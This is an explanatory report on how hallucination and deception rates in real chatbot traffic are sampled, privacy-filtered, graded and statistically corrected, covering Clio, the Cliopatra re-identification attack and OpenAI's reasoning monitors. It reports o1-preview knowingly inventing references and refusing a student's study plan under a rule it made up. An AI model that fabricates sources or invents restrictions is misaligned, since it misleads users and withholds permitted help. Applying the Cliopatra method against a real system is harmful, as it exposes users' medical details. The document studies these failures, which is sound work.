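The topic filter removed about 47% of the 48,000 dialogues. If 10% of replies in those dialogues contained a hallucination, and the 400 labelled dialogues, with a rate of 31.4%, fairly represent the rest, the overall rate before filtering would be 0.533 × 31.4% + 0.467 × 10% = 21.4%. If the removed dialogues had a rate of 50%, which is conceivable if faulty code counts as hallucination, the overall rate would be 40.1%. Ren and colleagues left these dialogues out because they are hard to judge objectively, so the true rate would be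 difficult to establish even with more work.

Filling places in proportion to cluster size keeps the mix of topics, but taking the dialogues nearest each cluster's centre favours typical ones within each topic. Among geography questions, for example, this may mean more capital cities and fewer small villages, which would lower the rate. A random draw from each cluster would have avoided this problem and given the result a margin of error. For a simple random sample of 400 dialogues with the same results, that margin would be about 4 percentage points either way. It would cover only chance variation in the sampling, not the effects of the earlier filtering.

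The labels also add some uncertainty. Three annotators independently labelled the first 200 dialogues, and their agreement on which replies contained hallucinations had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.591, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of the three then labelled the other 200 alone. Of the 251 hallucinations in 800 replies, 157 conflicted with known facts, 85 with the user's request and 9 with something else in the conversation. Counting only conflicts with facts, the rate is 19.6%, which is probably closer to what most readers mean by a hallucination rate.

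Rates also varied by topic, from 0% for jokes to 60% for mathematics and for questions about dates and times. Each topic had only about 17 dialogues on average, so the individual figures are rough, but the spread is wide enough that the choice of topics greatly affects the overall rate. Results for questions about dates also depend on the product, because a model has no access to the current date unless someone supplies it, and a chatbot's developer can do so in the standing instructions.

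AuthenHallu uses real conversations, which is a good reason to prefer it to invented examples for its main purpose, testing software that detects hallucinations. Ren and colleagues also describe it as a faithful reflection of how models hallucinate in everyday use, but its 31.4% hallucination rate has two problems as an estimate for 2023 traffic. The filters removed most of the log, and the log came from a site for trying out models, whose default model few people would have used elsewhere. Vicuna-13B produced the replies in 183 of the 400 dialogues, while commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google produced them in 28, including 5 from GPT-4. Even without the filters, the rate would mostly reflect Vicuna-13B and other small open models.

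The figure is even less informative about the chatbots of 2026, because all 25 models date from 2023 or earlier. A current model might answer the same questions with far fewer errors, and people may ask it different questions. Putting the old questions to a current model would account for the change in models, but not for any change in what people ask.

### Difficult prompts from real logs

Ren and colleagues tried to find typical dialogues. Other test makers search logs for difficult prompts, for the same reasons they write hard questions. The resulting tests contain real users' prompts, but not a random sample of them.

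Zhu, Yang and Sun (2024) built *HaluEval-Wild* from about 100,000 ShareGPT dialogues. They had noticed that ChatGPT often used phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" when a question was difficult for it, so they trained a classifier to recognise questions likely to get such replies. The classifier picked out 8,067 questions, which they sorted into five categories, including complex reasoning and requests for information outside the model's training data. They then kept only questions on which Alpaca, a weak model from 2023, hallucinated, until they had 100 in each category.

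Alpaca hallucinated on 99.2% of the test, GPT-3.5 Turbo on 35.5% and GPT-4 Turbo on 18.6%. Alpaca's rate follows from how the test makers chose the questions. GPT-4 Turbo's is the average of five category rates, ranging from 9% to 33%, which count equally because they wanted 100 questions in each category. Users could easily ask these kinds of questions in other proportions. The first step of the search was also odd, because the classifier learned from phrases that usually introduce an abstention or a refusal. The search therefore began with questions that ChatGPT had tended to decline, and may have missed many that it confidently got wrong. Zhu, Yang and Sun acknowledge that their questions may not represent everyday use.

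*FactBench* (2024) selects more directly for factual errors. It takes prompts from real use and rates their suitability by how often strong models answer them incorrectly or inconclusively.

Selection of this kind can also change how far apart two models appear. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score prompts from their own log, on a scale of 1 to 10, for how well each would test a model. Users preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's 52% of the time on 50 high-scoring prompts and 22% of the time on 50 low-scoring ones. All 100 prompts came from real users, but a test made from the high-scoring prompts would suggest a much larger difference between the models than one made from the low-scoring prompts.

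Choosing prompts because a particular model failed on them can make that model seem to improve when it hasn't changed. If a model has a 10% chance of hallucinating each time it answers a prompt, it will fail on about 100 of 1,000 prompts. If a tester keeps those 100 and runs the same model on them again, it will fail on about 10, and its hallucination rate will seem to have fallen from 100% to 10%. Real failures are more repeatable than this, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it favours any new model that a tester compares with an old one on the old one's failures. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which Williams and colleagues used as a baseline for their forecasts, are real messages that had previously led models to misbehave, so results on them could have this bias.

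*WildHallucinations* replaces users' questions with its own. The researchers extracted 7,917 names from non-toxic English messages in WildChat, then asked each model to write a paragraph about each name. A user who mentioned a town, for example, may have wanted a story set there. Each name also counts once, however many people mentioned it. About 52% of the names had no Wikipedia page among their sources, so the test covers obscure subjects that tests based on Wikipedia miss. But so that they could check the answers, the researchers removed names with more than one meaning and names for which they found no usable web page. This probably removed some of the subjects that models are most likely to invent things about.

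### What a developer's own sample leaves out

A company with a popular chatbot does not have to attract volunteers to a separate website. It can sample its own traffic, with its current models and the product as people use it. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of ChatGPT models between August 2025 and March 2026. Even so, for most of their experiments they left out several kinds of use:

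- users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models
- Temporary Chats, an option for conversations that ChatGPT does not keep in the user's history
- OpenAI's employees and customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
- traffic from the API, through which other companies' software uses the models, and from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool
- conversations with file attachments, which their software could not process

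They also studied only "Thinking" models, which reason at some length before they reply. They say their estimates best represent this "filtered slice" of traffic.

Letting a company use one's data is a smaller commitment than letting it be published, so this sample probably covers a wider range of people than WildChat. But people who opt out or open a temporary chat may do so because of what they are about to ask. If they ask more about illness or legal trouble, the sample will contain too few of the questions on which a false answer could do serious harm. Because the sample has no attachments, it will contain few requests to summarise a report or explain a contract, where a model can misstate the contents of a document it has been given. API traffic may have a higher hallucination rate than ChatGPT, since much of it runs without web search.

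The effect of the exclusions depends on how much traffic was excluded and on its error rate. If the excluded traffic made up 40% of all replies and contained hallucinations twice as often as the rest, the rate for all traffic would be 1.4 times the measured one. Comparisons between successive models would be less affected, as long as OpenAI applied the same exclusions to both and people did not move between the products in the meantime. They would still not show an improvement limited to reading attached files.

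The one other way for outsiders to obtain conversations from the product itself is to have users request their own histories. *Bowling with ChatGPT* uses ChatGPT histories that people requested under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. These histories cover the same person over a longer period than most public logs can, but they come only from people willing to request their records and hand them to a researcher.

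## Analysing private conversations without reading them

Users tell chatbots about their illnesses, employers and marriages, so a company cannot simply have staff read the logs to learn how its model behaves in use. Staff could also read only a tiny fraction of the millions of messages that arrive each day. Some companies instead have a language model read the conversations and pass on only general descriptions or counts. This protects users' privacy, but it also removes much of what an analyst would need to tell whether an answer was true.

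### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built to study conversations with Claude. It works in seven steps:

1. Clio takes a random sample of conversations.
2. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted and in which language. The answers are called facets. When a facet is a written summary, the model must keep it to two sentences and leave out personal details and all proper nouns.
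3. Software converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then sorts them into clusters, often thousands of them.
4. Clio discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or too few conversations.
5. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 summaries from each remaining cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it. It writes a title and a short description that set the cluster apart from its neighbours.
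6. The same model acts as a privacy auditor. It rates each description from 1 (identifies a person or a small group) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes the clusters that contain private information.
7. The model sorts the clusters under broader headings, and those under broader ones still, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen headings and work down.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Anthropic keeps the number of clusters secret because people who misuse Claude could use it to work out how much they can do before their conversations form a separate cluster.

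The privacy steps apply to research on how people use Claude. When Anthropic investigates misuse, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the audit, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts.

### Sampling replies or sampling conversations

Clio's first step is to sample conversations, which it can do in two ways. It can draw conversations at random and read each in full, so a long conversation is as likely to be sampled as a short one. It can also draw Claude's replies at random and read each conversation up to the chosen reply, keeping only the later reply if it draws two from the same conversation. Long conversations make up more of the sample under this second method, because a conversation with 20 replies has 20 chances of being drawn and one with 2 replies has 2.

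Suppose a log contains 900 conversations with 2 replies each and 100 conversations with 20 replies each. The long ones are 10% of conversations but contain 2,000 of the 3,800 replies, or 53%. If users dispute an answer in 5% of the short conversations and 30% of the long ones, the estimated share of conversations with a dispute would be 7.5% from a sample of conversations, but up to 18% from a small sample of replies.

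The second figure would be lower in practice because Clio analyses each conversation only up to the chosen reply, so it misses any later dispute, including the user's reaction to that reply. Sampling replies is therefore better for studying what Claude writes than for studying how users respond.

Tamkin and colleagues sampled replies to compare languages and to test privacy. They sampled conversations to describe general use and to check Anthropic's safety classifiers, models that flag harmful conversations. Percentages of replies are not directly comparable with percentages of conversations.

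### How accurate the descriptions are

Tamkin and colleagues checked most steps by hand. They also tested the whole system on invented conversations whose topics they knew in advance.

| What they checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Summaries of 100 random conversations | 93% accurate |
| Summaries of 100 conversations flagged as potentially harmful | 98% accurate |
| Cluster titles, random conversations | 99% accurate |
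| Conversations that did not clearly belong in their cluster | 3% |
| Titles of broader headings, random conversations | 95% accurate |
| Topics of 19,476 invented ordinary conversations | 94% correct |
| Topics of 19,488 invented harmful conversations | 84% correct |

Accuracy on the ordinary topics varied little across 15 languages, from 93% in Georgian to 95% in English. Guessing would have got about 5% right. But Claude wrote each invented conversation to fit a given topic, so these may have been easier to sort than real ones.

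The summaries failed mainly on long conversations about several topics, where the model sometimes left out some of the user's requests. It could easily omit a factual question asked in passing.

An error rate of a few per cent hardly matters for a topic that makes up a tenth of traffic, but for a behaviour that occurs in one conversation in a hundred, false alarms could outnumber real cases. The tests also covered topics and potential harm, which a model can usually judge from the text alone. To judge whether an answer was correct, the model would also need to know the right answer.

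Tamkin and colleagues used a model to check a sample of 5,000 conversations for private information. It found some in about 10% of the original conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. On a separate set of 1,237 examples, the model correctly identified whether the text was private 98% of the time.

### What clusters can show about knowledge failures

Clio is well suited to measuring each type of prompt's share of a model's traffic. In a million Claude conversations from October 2024, building web and mobile applications accounted for more than 10%, and writing, research and education for 6% to 10% each. Tamkin and colleagues found a different mix when they ran Clio on the two public logs. WildChat contained many requests to write prompts for an image generator, and LMSYS-Chat-1M contained more attempts to test a model's limits.

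Clio can also estimate how often a behaviour occurs if it is visible in the conversation. An analyst adds a question for the model to answer about each conversation, then colours a map of the clusters by the results. Tamkin and colleagues give the fraction of refusals as an example. To study knowledge failures, an analyst could ask separately whether Claude said it did not know and whether it declined because of a rule, since a single question about "declining" would mix abstention with refusal.

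Conversation summaries can also show when users dispute answers. One of the example summaries in Clio's instructions describes a user who needed several attempts to get the right answer about fixing a dishwasher. If users disputed, say, 4% of answers about medieval history and 1% of answers about cooking, a tester would have a good reason to write more history questions. The percentages would not be error rates, because users miss some false answers and dispute some true ones.

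Clio can also reveal topics where a safeguard is too strict. Using 500,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues compared two measures for each cluster: how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged its conversations, and how concerning Claude rated it. The measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers often flagged harmless requests for help with CVs and conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Comparing refusal rates with the same ratings could show where Claude turns down harmless requests.

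The method works less well for obscure facts, which models hallucinate about most. Few people ask about any one small village or minor scientist, so Clio groups such questions either into a broad general-knowledge cluster, where easier questions lower the failure rate, or into a small cluster that it discards. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot find rare behaviours or prove that a behaviour is absent. They add that the privacy measures may hide some clusters about public figures and organisations.

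### Fixed categories in the ChatGPT usage study

A simpler approach is to decide on the categories in advance and have a model assign each message to one. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, did this with one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. OpenAI's software first removed personal details. A small GPT-5 model then labelled each message, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and the researchers saw only the labels.

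They found that requests for practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice, made up about 29% of messages throughout. Writing's share fell from 36% to 24% in a year, while the share of requests for information rose from 14% to 24%. Total messages grew more than fivefold over the same period, so the number of requests for information must have grown more than eightfold.

The growing share of requests for information matters for any test of factual accuracy. If replies to these requests contained hallucinations 10% of the time and all other replies 3% of the time, that growth alone would raise the overall hallucination rate from about 4.0% to 4.7%.

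Checking the labels on the ChatGPT messages would have required someone to read the messages, so Chatterji and colleagues had annotators label 149 messages from WildChat instead. The table gives the agreement as kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect).

| Label | Model and majority of annotators | Pairs of annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the message is for work | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Asking, doing or expressing | 0.74 | 0.60 |
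| Topic | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Whether the user was satisfied | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The model's higher figures in the first three rows do not mean that it labels better than a person, because a majority view is more consistent than one annotator's. The model chose "seeking information" as the topic less often than the annotators did, so the true share may be above 24%. This correction is uncertain because WildChat's users differ from ChatGPT's.

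The satisfaction label comes closest to measuring failure. It records whether the user's next message expresses satisfaction. By July 2025, "good" interactions were more than four times as common as "bad" ones, up from about three times in late 2024. However, the label barely agrees with human judgement (kappa = 0.14). Chatterji and colleagues also compared it with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of about 60,000 replies. After a thumbs-down, the model was about as likely to label the interaction good as bad.

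Even a perfect satisfaction label would not measure accuracy, because a user who believes a false answer may be satisfied with it. The annotators did not see ChatGPT's replies, partly because judging them can require expertise.

For part of the study, Chatterji and colleagues linked messages to users' occupations and withheld any figure based on fewer than 100 users. Among legal workers' job-related messages, only one kind of activity had enough users to be reported. The study therefore cannot show in detail what lawyers ask for at work, although invented court cases are a well-known form of hallucination.

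### Removing details and checking facts

The more detail a system removes from a conversation, the harder it becomes to check whether an answer was true. Tamkin and colleagues give an example from WildChat in which a user pasted in a multiple-choice question about which of several issues the American colonists did not have with England. The summary says only that the user wanted answers to multiple-choice questions about the colonies and England. The cluster title refers to multiple-choice questions on historical and political topics, and the broadest heading refers to academic writing and research.

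Someone with the original conversation could mark the answer right or wrong in a minute, but even a historian could not do so from the summary, because it contains neither the options nor the reply. Clio's instructions do not specifically forbid dates and figures, but a two-sentence description of a request has little room for them.

One solution is to check the facts before removing the details. A model could read the full conversation inside the company's secure system and release only a verdict, such as "contains a false claim". Clio already has most of what this requires. Its instruction to omit names applies only to written answers. For scores from 1 to 5, the model reads the whole conversation and returns a number. Anthropic's 2026 figures on successful conversations also relied on Claude's own judgement of each one.

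In the ChatGPT study, the software removed personal details before the model saw the message. That does little harm when the task is to tell a recipe from a translation, but a grader working from the same redacted text could not check a claim about a person whose name the software had deleted.

A grader would also need a way to look up facts. Claude 3 Haiku is a small model and may be unable to answer a question that a larger one got wrong. It could search the web, but its searches might send private details outside the secure system.

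Outsiders would also have to trust the grader, because the company could not show them the conversations the grader had graded. Authorised staff could check a sample, as they did with 200 of Clio's summaries. Researchers could test the grader on a public log, as Chatterji and colleagues did with their labels, but the grader might perform differently on private conversations.

### The Cliopatra attack

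Companies could keep more detail in the summaries if they were confident that nobody could use it to identify a user. In *Cliopatra*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue that even the present level of detail is unsafe. They consider an attacker who knows a little about someone, such as their age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn their diagnosis. The attacker opens accounts with the chatbot and adds conversations designed to make the system reveal the target's details in a published description.

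The researchers attacked their own copy of Anthropic's system, not the live one. They ran the copy on 1,000 WildChat conversations plus invented medical ones, with 100 targets in all. When the copy used Claude models, the attacker named the right disease for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for a model that guessed from age, gender and symptom alone. When it used other companies' models, the attacker was right for 42% to 81% of targets.

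An attacker who answered only when the published description contained a match could answer for 17% of targets with the Claude models, and every answer was right. The share fell as the sample grew, from 26% of targets with 1,000 conversations to 2% with 100,000 for an attacker who knew five symptoms. Clio's published usage results come from a million conversations or more, so the share there would probably be lower still. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a system that reliably exposes even a few people has failed to protect them.

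Their results seem to conflict with Anthropic's privacy tests. In the copy that used Claude models, 49% of the first-stage summaries of the medical conversations still mentioned the disease, whereas Tamkin and colleagues found private information in only 1.5% of summaries. Much of the gap comes from what each team counted as private. Anthropic's scale measures whether a text identifies someone, so one of its examples gives the top privacy rating to a description of a user's severe suicidal thoughts that doesn't indicate who the user is. Annamalai and colleagues count the diagnosis as a leak because an attacker who already knows a few facts can connect it to a person. They also chose only medical conversations, which are unusually sensitive.

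They left the privacy auditor out of these main experiments. They tested it separately and report that such auditing is unreliable and misses major leaks.

According to Annamalai and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but commented on how feasible the attack would be. It said it was exploring stronger filters for sensitive content and tighter limits on who could use Clio. In August 2026 it began a pilot that gave outside researchers access to the system, now called Anthropic Insights, and published some of the resulting descriptions. It also reported that outside testers had been "unable to reidentify any users". Annamalai and colleagues object that this audit did not consider people outside Anthropic who add their own conversations, and that the pilot gives such people more reason to try the attack.

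The experiment shows that several layers of instructions to a model can all fail against someone who tries to defeat them, but it does not show that any real user's details have leaked. A real attacker would also need the target's conversation to be in the sample, which they could not control. One of the three researchers, Peter Kairouz of Google, helped develop a competing system.

Stronger filters would make facts harder to check. If Clio removed every diagnosis from its summaries, this attack would reveal little, but a doctor reading the summaries would be even less able to tell whether Claude's advice was sound.

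### Differential privacy and rare behaviours

The competing system uses differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the published results would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. Analysts usually achieve it by adding random noise to every count and withholding any category with too few people.

The noise has the same typical size whether a count is large or small, so it distorts counts of rare behaviours most. In the simplest method, where each person contributes one conversation to a count, the noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε. Epsilon (ε) limits how much the results can reveal about anyone, with smaller values giving stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, the noise is typically about 14 conversations either way. That would change a count of 1,000 by about 1.4%. But a behaviour that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 would appear about 10 times in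 a sample of 100,000, and the noise would be larger than the count.

A large company can reduce this problem with a bigger sample. In 10 million conversations, the same behaviour would occur about 1,000 times, and the noise would hardly matter. But to find out where it occurred, an analyst would have to divide those cases among hundreds of topics, and many counts would be small again. Asking further questions about the same conversations also weakens the privacy guarantee, unless the analyst adds more noise to each answer.

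*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies differential privacy to chatbot logs. The system, developed at Google, groups conversations with a private clustering method and selects keywords for each group. It then describes each group using keywords that many conversations share, so no single conversation has much influence on the description.

Google has since used Urania to study requests to its image generator, Nano Banana, in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026). The researchers could not view individual images or conversations. They report that in Urania's earlier tests, evaluators preferred its descriptions to those from a method without the privacy guarantee. However, evaluators may prefer a description that contains nothing a fact-checker could use. The study examines what people asked for, not whether the results were accurate.

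Differential privacy makes fact-checking especially difficult. A false claim about an obscure subject may appear in only one conversation, and differential privacy is designed to keep such details out of the results. A company could still have a grader judge full conversations and publish a noisy count of the errors, but it could not publish the false claims themselves for others to check.

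## Judging whether an answer in real traffic was wrong

To count errors in real traffic, a grader (a person or model that labels responses) must decide which answers were false. This is fairly easy on a test such as SimpleQA, which has an answer key. Real users' questions come without a key, and for many of them nobody could write one.

Some questions are open-ended. There are many good ways to plan a week in Portugal, but any itinerary might include a museum that has closed. Other questions are personal, such as whether a landlord may keep a deposit, which depends on the lease and the state of the flat. Answers can also go out of date, so a train fare that was right in March may be wrong when a grader checks it in June. And if a user asks what a clause in an attached contract means, the grader needs to see the contract to tell whether the explanation is accurate.

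Even graders who can see everything need the right knowledge. Ren and colleagues describe a user who asked whether an object falling from 100 metres hits the ground with the same energy as an object gains by being lifted that high. The model answered no, then gave two almost identical definitions of potential energy. A grader who knows some physics would see that the answer should be yes, but others might accept the confident explanation. The team's three annotators had computing degrees and special training, but they still needed a lead annotator to settle their disagreements.

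### Checking an answer claim by claim

The usual procedure is to break a response into separate claims and check each one. OpenAI published its instructions for doing this on two public sets of factual questions, which it used to test GPT-5:

1. A model, o3, lists the factual claims in the response, each as a sentence that makes sense alone. It leaves out fiction, repeated claims and claims unrelated to the prompt.
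2. The claims go to another copy of o3 in batches of ten.
3. That copy searches the web, up to three times per claim, and labels each claim true, false or unsure. It also gives its evidence.
4. The tester combines the labels into a rate, such as the share of claims that are false.

Each step can change the result. In OpenAI's example, the first model splits two sentences about Barack Obama into six claims, including that he is a politician and that he is an attorney. If the response had given the wrong dates for his presidency, one claim in six would be false, but it would be one in two if the model had kept each sentence whole.

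The first step also limits which errors the grader can find. The instructions call for facts about the world, such as people, places and events, so a mistake in a calculation or a piece of code may never reach the fact-checker. Searching the web would not help much with one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a puzzle about the prices of a bat and a ball in which the model wrote down the right equation and then got the algebra wrong.

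The error rate also depends on how the tester counts claims that the grader labels "unsure". Suppose a grader labels 85 claims true, 5 false and 10 unsure. The error rate is 5% if unsure claims count as correct, 15% if they count as errors and 5.6% if the tester leaves them out. Graders are probably unsure more often about obscure subjects, where models hallucinate most, because less has been written about them.

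Under OpenAI's instructions, the grader ignores statements such as "no reliable information is available" on a topic if the tested model had no web access. This prevents it from marking an honest abstention as a hallucination, but it also means that the grader doesn't penalize a model for wrongly suggesting that nobody knows the answer.

### What 75% agreement shows

OpenAI had a grader with web access identify major and minor factual errors in responses to prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. To validate the grader, people independently judged whether claims it had extracted were factual, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did, which gave OpenAI confidence in the grader.

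This is plausible, since a model that searches for every claim may be more thorough than a person with limited time. But the 75% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the claims were false. If people considered 10% of the claims false, a grader that marked every claim true would agree with them 90% of the time.

The 75% figure also fits poorly with the grader's results. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart covering four models, the grader marked between 4.5% and 12.9% of claims as incorrect. If the validation claims were a random sample of these, labelled simply right or wrong, each disagreement would be a claim that only the grader or only the people marked wrong. If the people also marked fewer claims wrong than the grader did, the grader must have marked more than 12.5% wrong to produce 25% disagreement. Even at 12.9%, the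 grader and the people would have had to mark almost entirely different claims wrong. More likely, the validation set contained unusually many doubtful claims, or the people had more than two labels to choose from. In either case, the grader's accuracy on ordinary traffic could be quite different from 75%.

Inspecting only the disagreements can't establish how accurate the grader is, because it misses claims that the grader and the people both got wrong, as well as errors in statements that the grader never extracted. Even infrequent grading mistakes can distort a low error rate. If the grader were right in 80% of the disagreements, it would still be wrong about 5% of all the validation claims, which is more than the 4.5% error rate it measured for the most accurate model. A stronger check would also include a random sample of the claims on which both agreed, and hide from the inspectors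 which label came from the grader.

### Sincere errors and knowing misstatements

OpenAI's other grader looks for deception, which the company defines as misrepresenting the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they reply, and the grader, called a monitor, reads it. In a representative set of conversations, the monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3 and about 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5.

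The monitor and the fact-checker find different failures. Suppose a model's reasoning gives 1874 as the year a town was founded, the reply repeats it, and the correct year is 1847. This is a sincere error because the reply is false but nothing in the reasoning suggests that the model had grounds to doubt it. A fact-checker can catch the error, but the monitor has nothing to flag. In a knowing misstatement, the reasoning contains evidence that the model made the information up or that the reply is untrue. ("Knowing" here describes the written reasoning and implies nothing about consciousness.) If a model claims to have looked up the date on a website it never opened, the monitor should flag the reply even if the date is correct.

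OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) shows what an earlier monitor of this kind found. OpenAI ran it on 102,443 responses from o1-preview to synthetic prompts, not real conversations, and it flagged 180 of them (0.17%):

| What the monitor flagged | Responses |
|---|---|
| Information omitted because of a policy that the model had invented | 91 |
| "Intentional hallucinations" | 43 |
| Other, mostly harmless | 46 |

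The intentional hallucinations occurred mainly when users asked for references that the model could not look up. In one case, a user who had been discussing detectors asked for relevant papers. The model's reasoning suggested that it knew it could not find any, but it gave references anyway. OpenAI searched for the first one and could not find it.

The largest group of flagged responses is closer to refusals. In OpenAI's example, a user wanted help with a study plan for a Chinese university, and the model declined because it reasoned that helping would be academic cheating. The rule was false, but the model relied on it openly in its reasoning. OpenAI does not consider these cases deception as such. Only about a quarter of the flagged responses were knowing hallucinations, so a "deception rate" needs to be broken down before comparing it with a hallucination rate.

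Sincere errors are probably much more common than deception. For o3, the factuality grader found at least one major error in 22% of responses, while the monitor flagged 4.8% for deception. The two figures may come from different sets of responses, and the monitor's cases include false statements about the model's actions. Still, a low deception rate is poor evidence that a model's answers are accurate.

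Reading the reasoning also has limits. OpenAI cautioned in 2024 that chains of thought might not be fully legible or faithful, so they might leave out or misstate what led to the reply. A deliberate misstatement that left no trace in the reasoning would look like a sincere error. A monitor can also misread the reasoning. In OpenAI's tests of its GPT-5.5 model with health questions, a monitor sometimes mistook an answer the model had only considered for the one it chose. A similar monitor might flag a model that considered inventing a reference but didn't.

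### Correcting the flagged share

The 4.8% figure is the share of responses the monitor flagged. It includes false alarms and leaves out cases the monitor missed. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders.

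The correction needs two properties of the grader. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real cases that the grader flags. Specificity is the share of other responses that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged responses are a mixture of real cases and false alarms:

flagged share = true prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − true prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

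true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

OpenAI tested its monitor on an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations and estimated that it flagged 84% of the deceptive ones (recall). It also reported that 81% of the conversations the monitor flagged were deceptive (precision). It did not report specificity, and the corrected figures depend heavily on it.

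| Specificity | True prevalence for o3 (4.8% flagged) | True prevalence for gpt-5-thinking (2.1% flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.7% | 2.5% |
| 99% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 98% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| 97% | 2.2% | impossible |
| 96% | 1.0% | impossible |

Lowering specificity from 99% to 96% reduces the estimate for o3 by more than three quarters. Most responses are honest, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many flags. Sensitivity matters less. With specificity at 99%, lowering sensitivity from 84% to 70% raises the estimate only from 4.6% to 5.5%.

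The last two entries for gpt-5-thinking are impossible because a specificity of 97% would produce flags on 3% of responses even if none were deceptive, and the monitor flagged only 2.1%. Its specificity for that model must therefore have been at least 97.9%. If it was the same for o3, the true prevalence for o3 would be between 3.3% and 5.7%, assuming that the sensitivity of 84% is right. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) sets out this kind of reasoning formally. A grader model's labels alone cannot determine the true prevalence, but limits on the grader's errors can narrow the range.

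Estimating specificity well enough takes many labels. If the true specificity is 99% and people check 100 honest responses, the uncertainty in specificity alone gives the 4.6% estimate a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points. Reducing that margin to half a point would take about 2,000 honest responses. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between honest and deceptive responses, which here gives a ratio of about five to one.

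A monitor's sensitivity can also depend on how clear-cut the cases are. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card describes another monitor, used on the company's internal coding agents, that assigned a high severity to 97.6% of a small set of clearly serious transcripts but to only 69% of borderline ones. Sensitivity measured on clear cases would therefore overstate how much deception a monitor catches in traffic where most of it is borderline.

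### Why precision does not carry over

A monitor's precision, the share of flagged responses that are deceptive, depends on how common deception is among the responses it checks, so OpenAI's precision of 81% can't be assumed to hold for traffic. A monitor with 84% sensitivity and 99% specificity has a precision of about 99% when half the responses are deceptive, 80% when 4.6% are, and 30% when 0.5% are.

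OpenAI did not report what share of the conversations in its internal set were deceptive. Suppose the set had 100 deceptive conversations and 100 honest ones. With a recall of 84%, the monitor would have flagged 84 of the deceptive ones. Since 81% of its flags were correct, it would also have flagged about 20 honest ones, a false-alarm rate of about 20%. At that rate, it would have flagged at least 20% of real traffic, but it flagged only 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's.

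So either the set was far from balanced, or its honest conversations were much easier to mistake for deception than ordinary ones. The second explanation is quite possible because testers often include difficult cases on purpose, as OpenAI did when testing a monitor for dangerous biological information.

The earlier o1 monitor raises the same problem. It was 92% accurate on a small internal set, and it flagged 0.17% of the 102,443 responses in the larger set. If it had been wrong about 8% of ordinary honest responses, it would have flagged about 8% of the larger set. Its accuracy on the small set is therefore a poor guide to how often it raised false alarms on the larger one.

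### One grader, two models

If a grader does better than chance and errs at the same rates on two models, the model with the higher share of flagged responses also has the higher share of real cases. In that case, gpt-5-thinking did deceive users less often than o3, as the flagged shares suggest. But the error rates may differ. If the monitor had the same sensitivity on both models but a specificity of 96% for o3 and 99% for gpt-5-thinking, the true prevalence would be 1.0% for o3 and 1.3% for gpt-5-thinking, making gpt-5-thinking slightly worse. These specificities are invented, and nothing suggests that the gap was so large.

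Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a reversal can happen with real graders. He had other models grade two models' answers to multiple-choice questions with known answers. He measured each grader by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On mathematics, the better grader had a J of 0.64 for one model's answers and 0.67 for the other's. On biology, its J was 0.18 for the first model and 0.53 for the second.

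The Rogan-Gladen correction also divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates. In the biology test, a correction that assumed the same error rates for both models estimated with high confidence that the better model was worse. In some of Fiedler's simulations, this kind of correction gave results further from the truth than the raw labels did. He recommends labelling some answers from each model and reporting J for both, along with the difference between the two values.

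OpenAI has encountered something similar in practice. The GPT-5.5 card reports more "fabricated facts" from GPT-5.5 than from GPT-5.4 Thinking on representative ChatGPT prompts. But OpenAI believes its process for removing personal details may cause false alarms in this category, possibly more for one model than the other. For instance, if software replaced a name in the user's message with a placeholder, a reply that supplied a name might look like a fabrication, and a model that used names more often would receive more false alarms. OpenAI does not say whether this is the cause, but said it would investigate further.

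The only kind of deception that the GPT-5 monitor found more often in gpt-5-thinking than in o3 was failing to cite sources when the standing instructions required it. OpenAI notes that in many of these cases there was nothing relevant to cite. Counting those cases as deception may have made gpt-5-thinking look worse than it was.

### Combining machine labels with human ones

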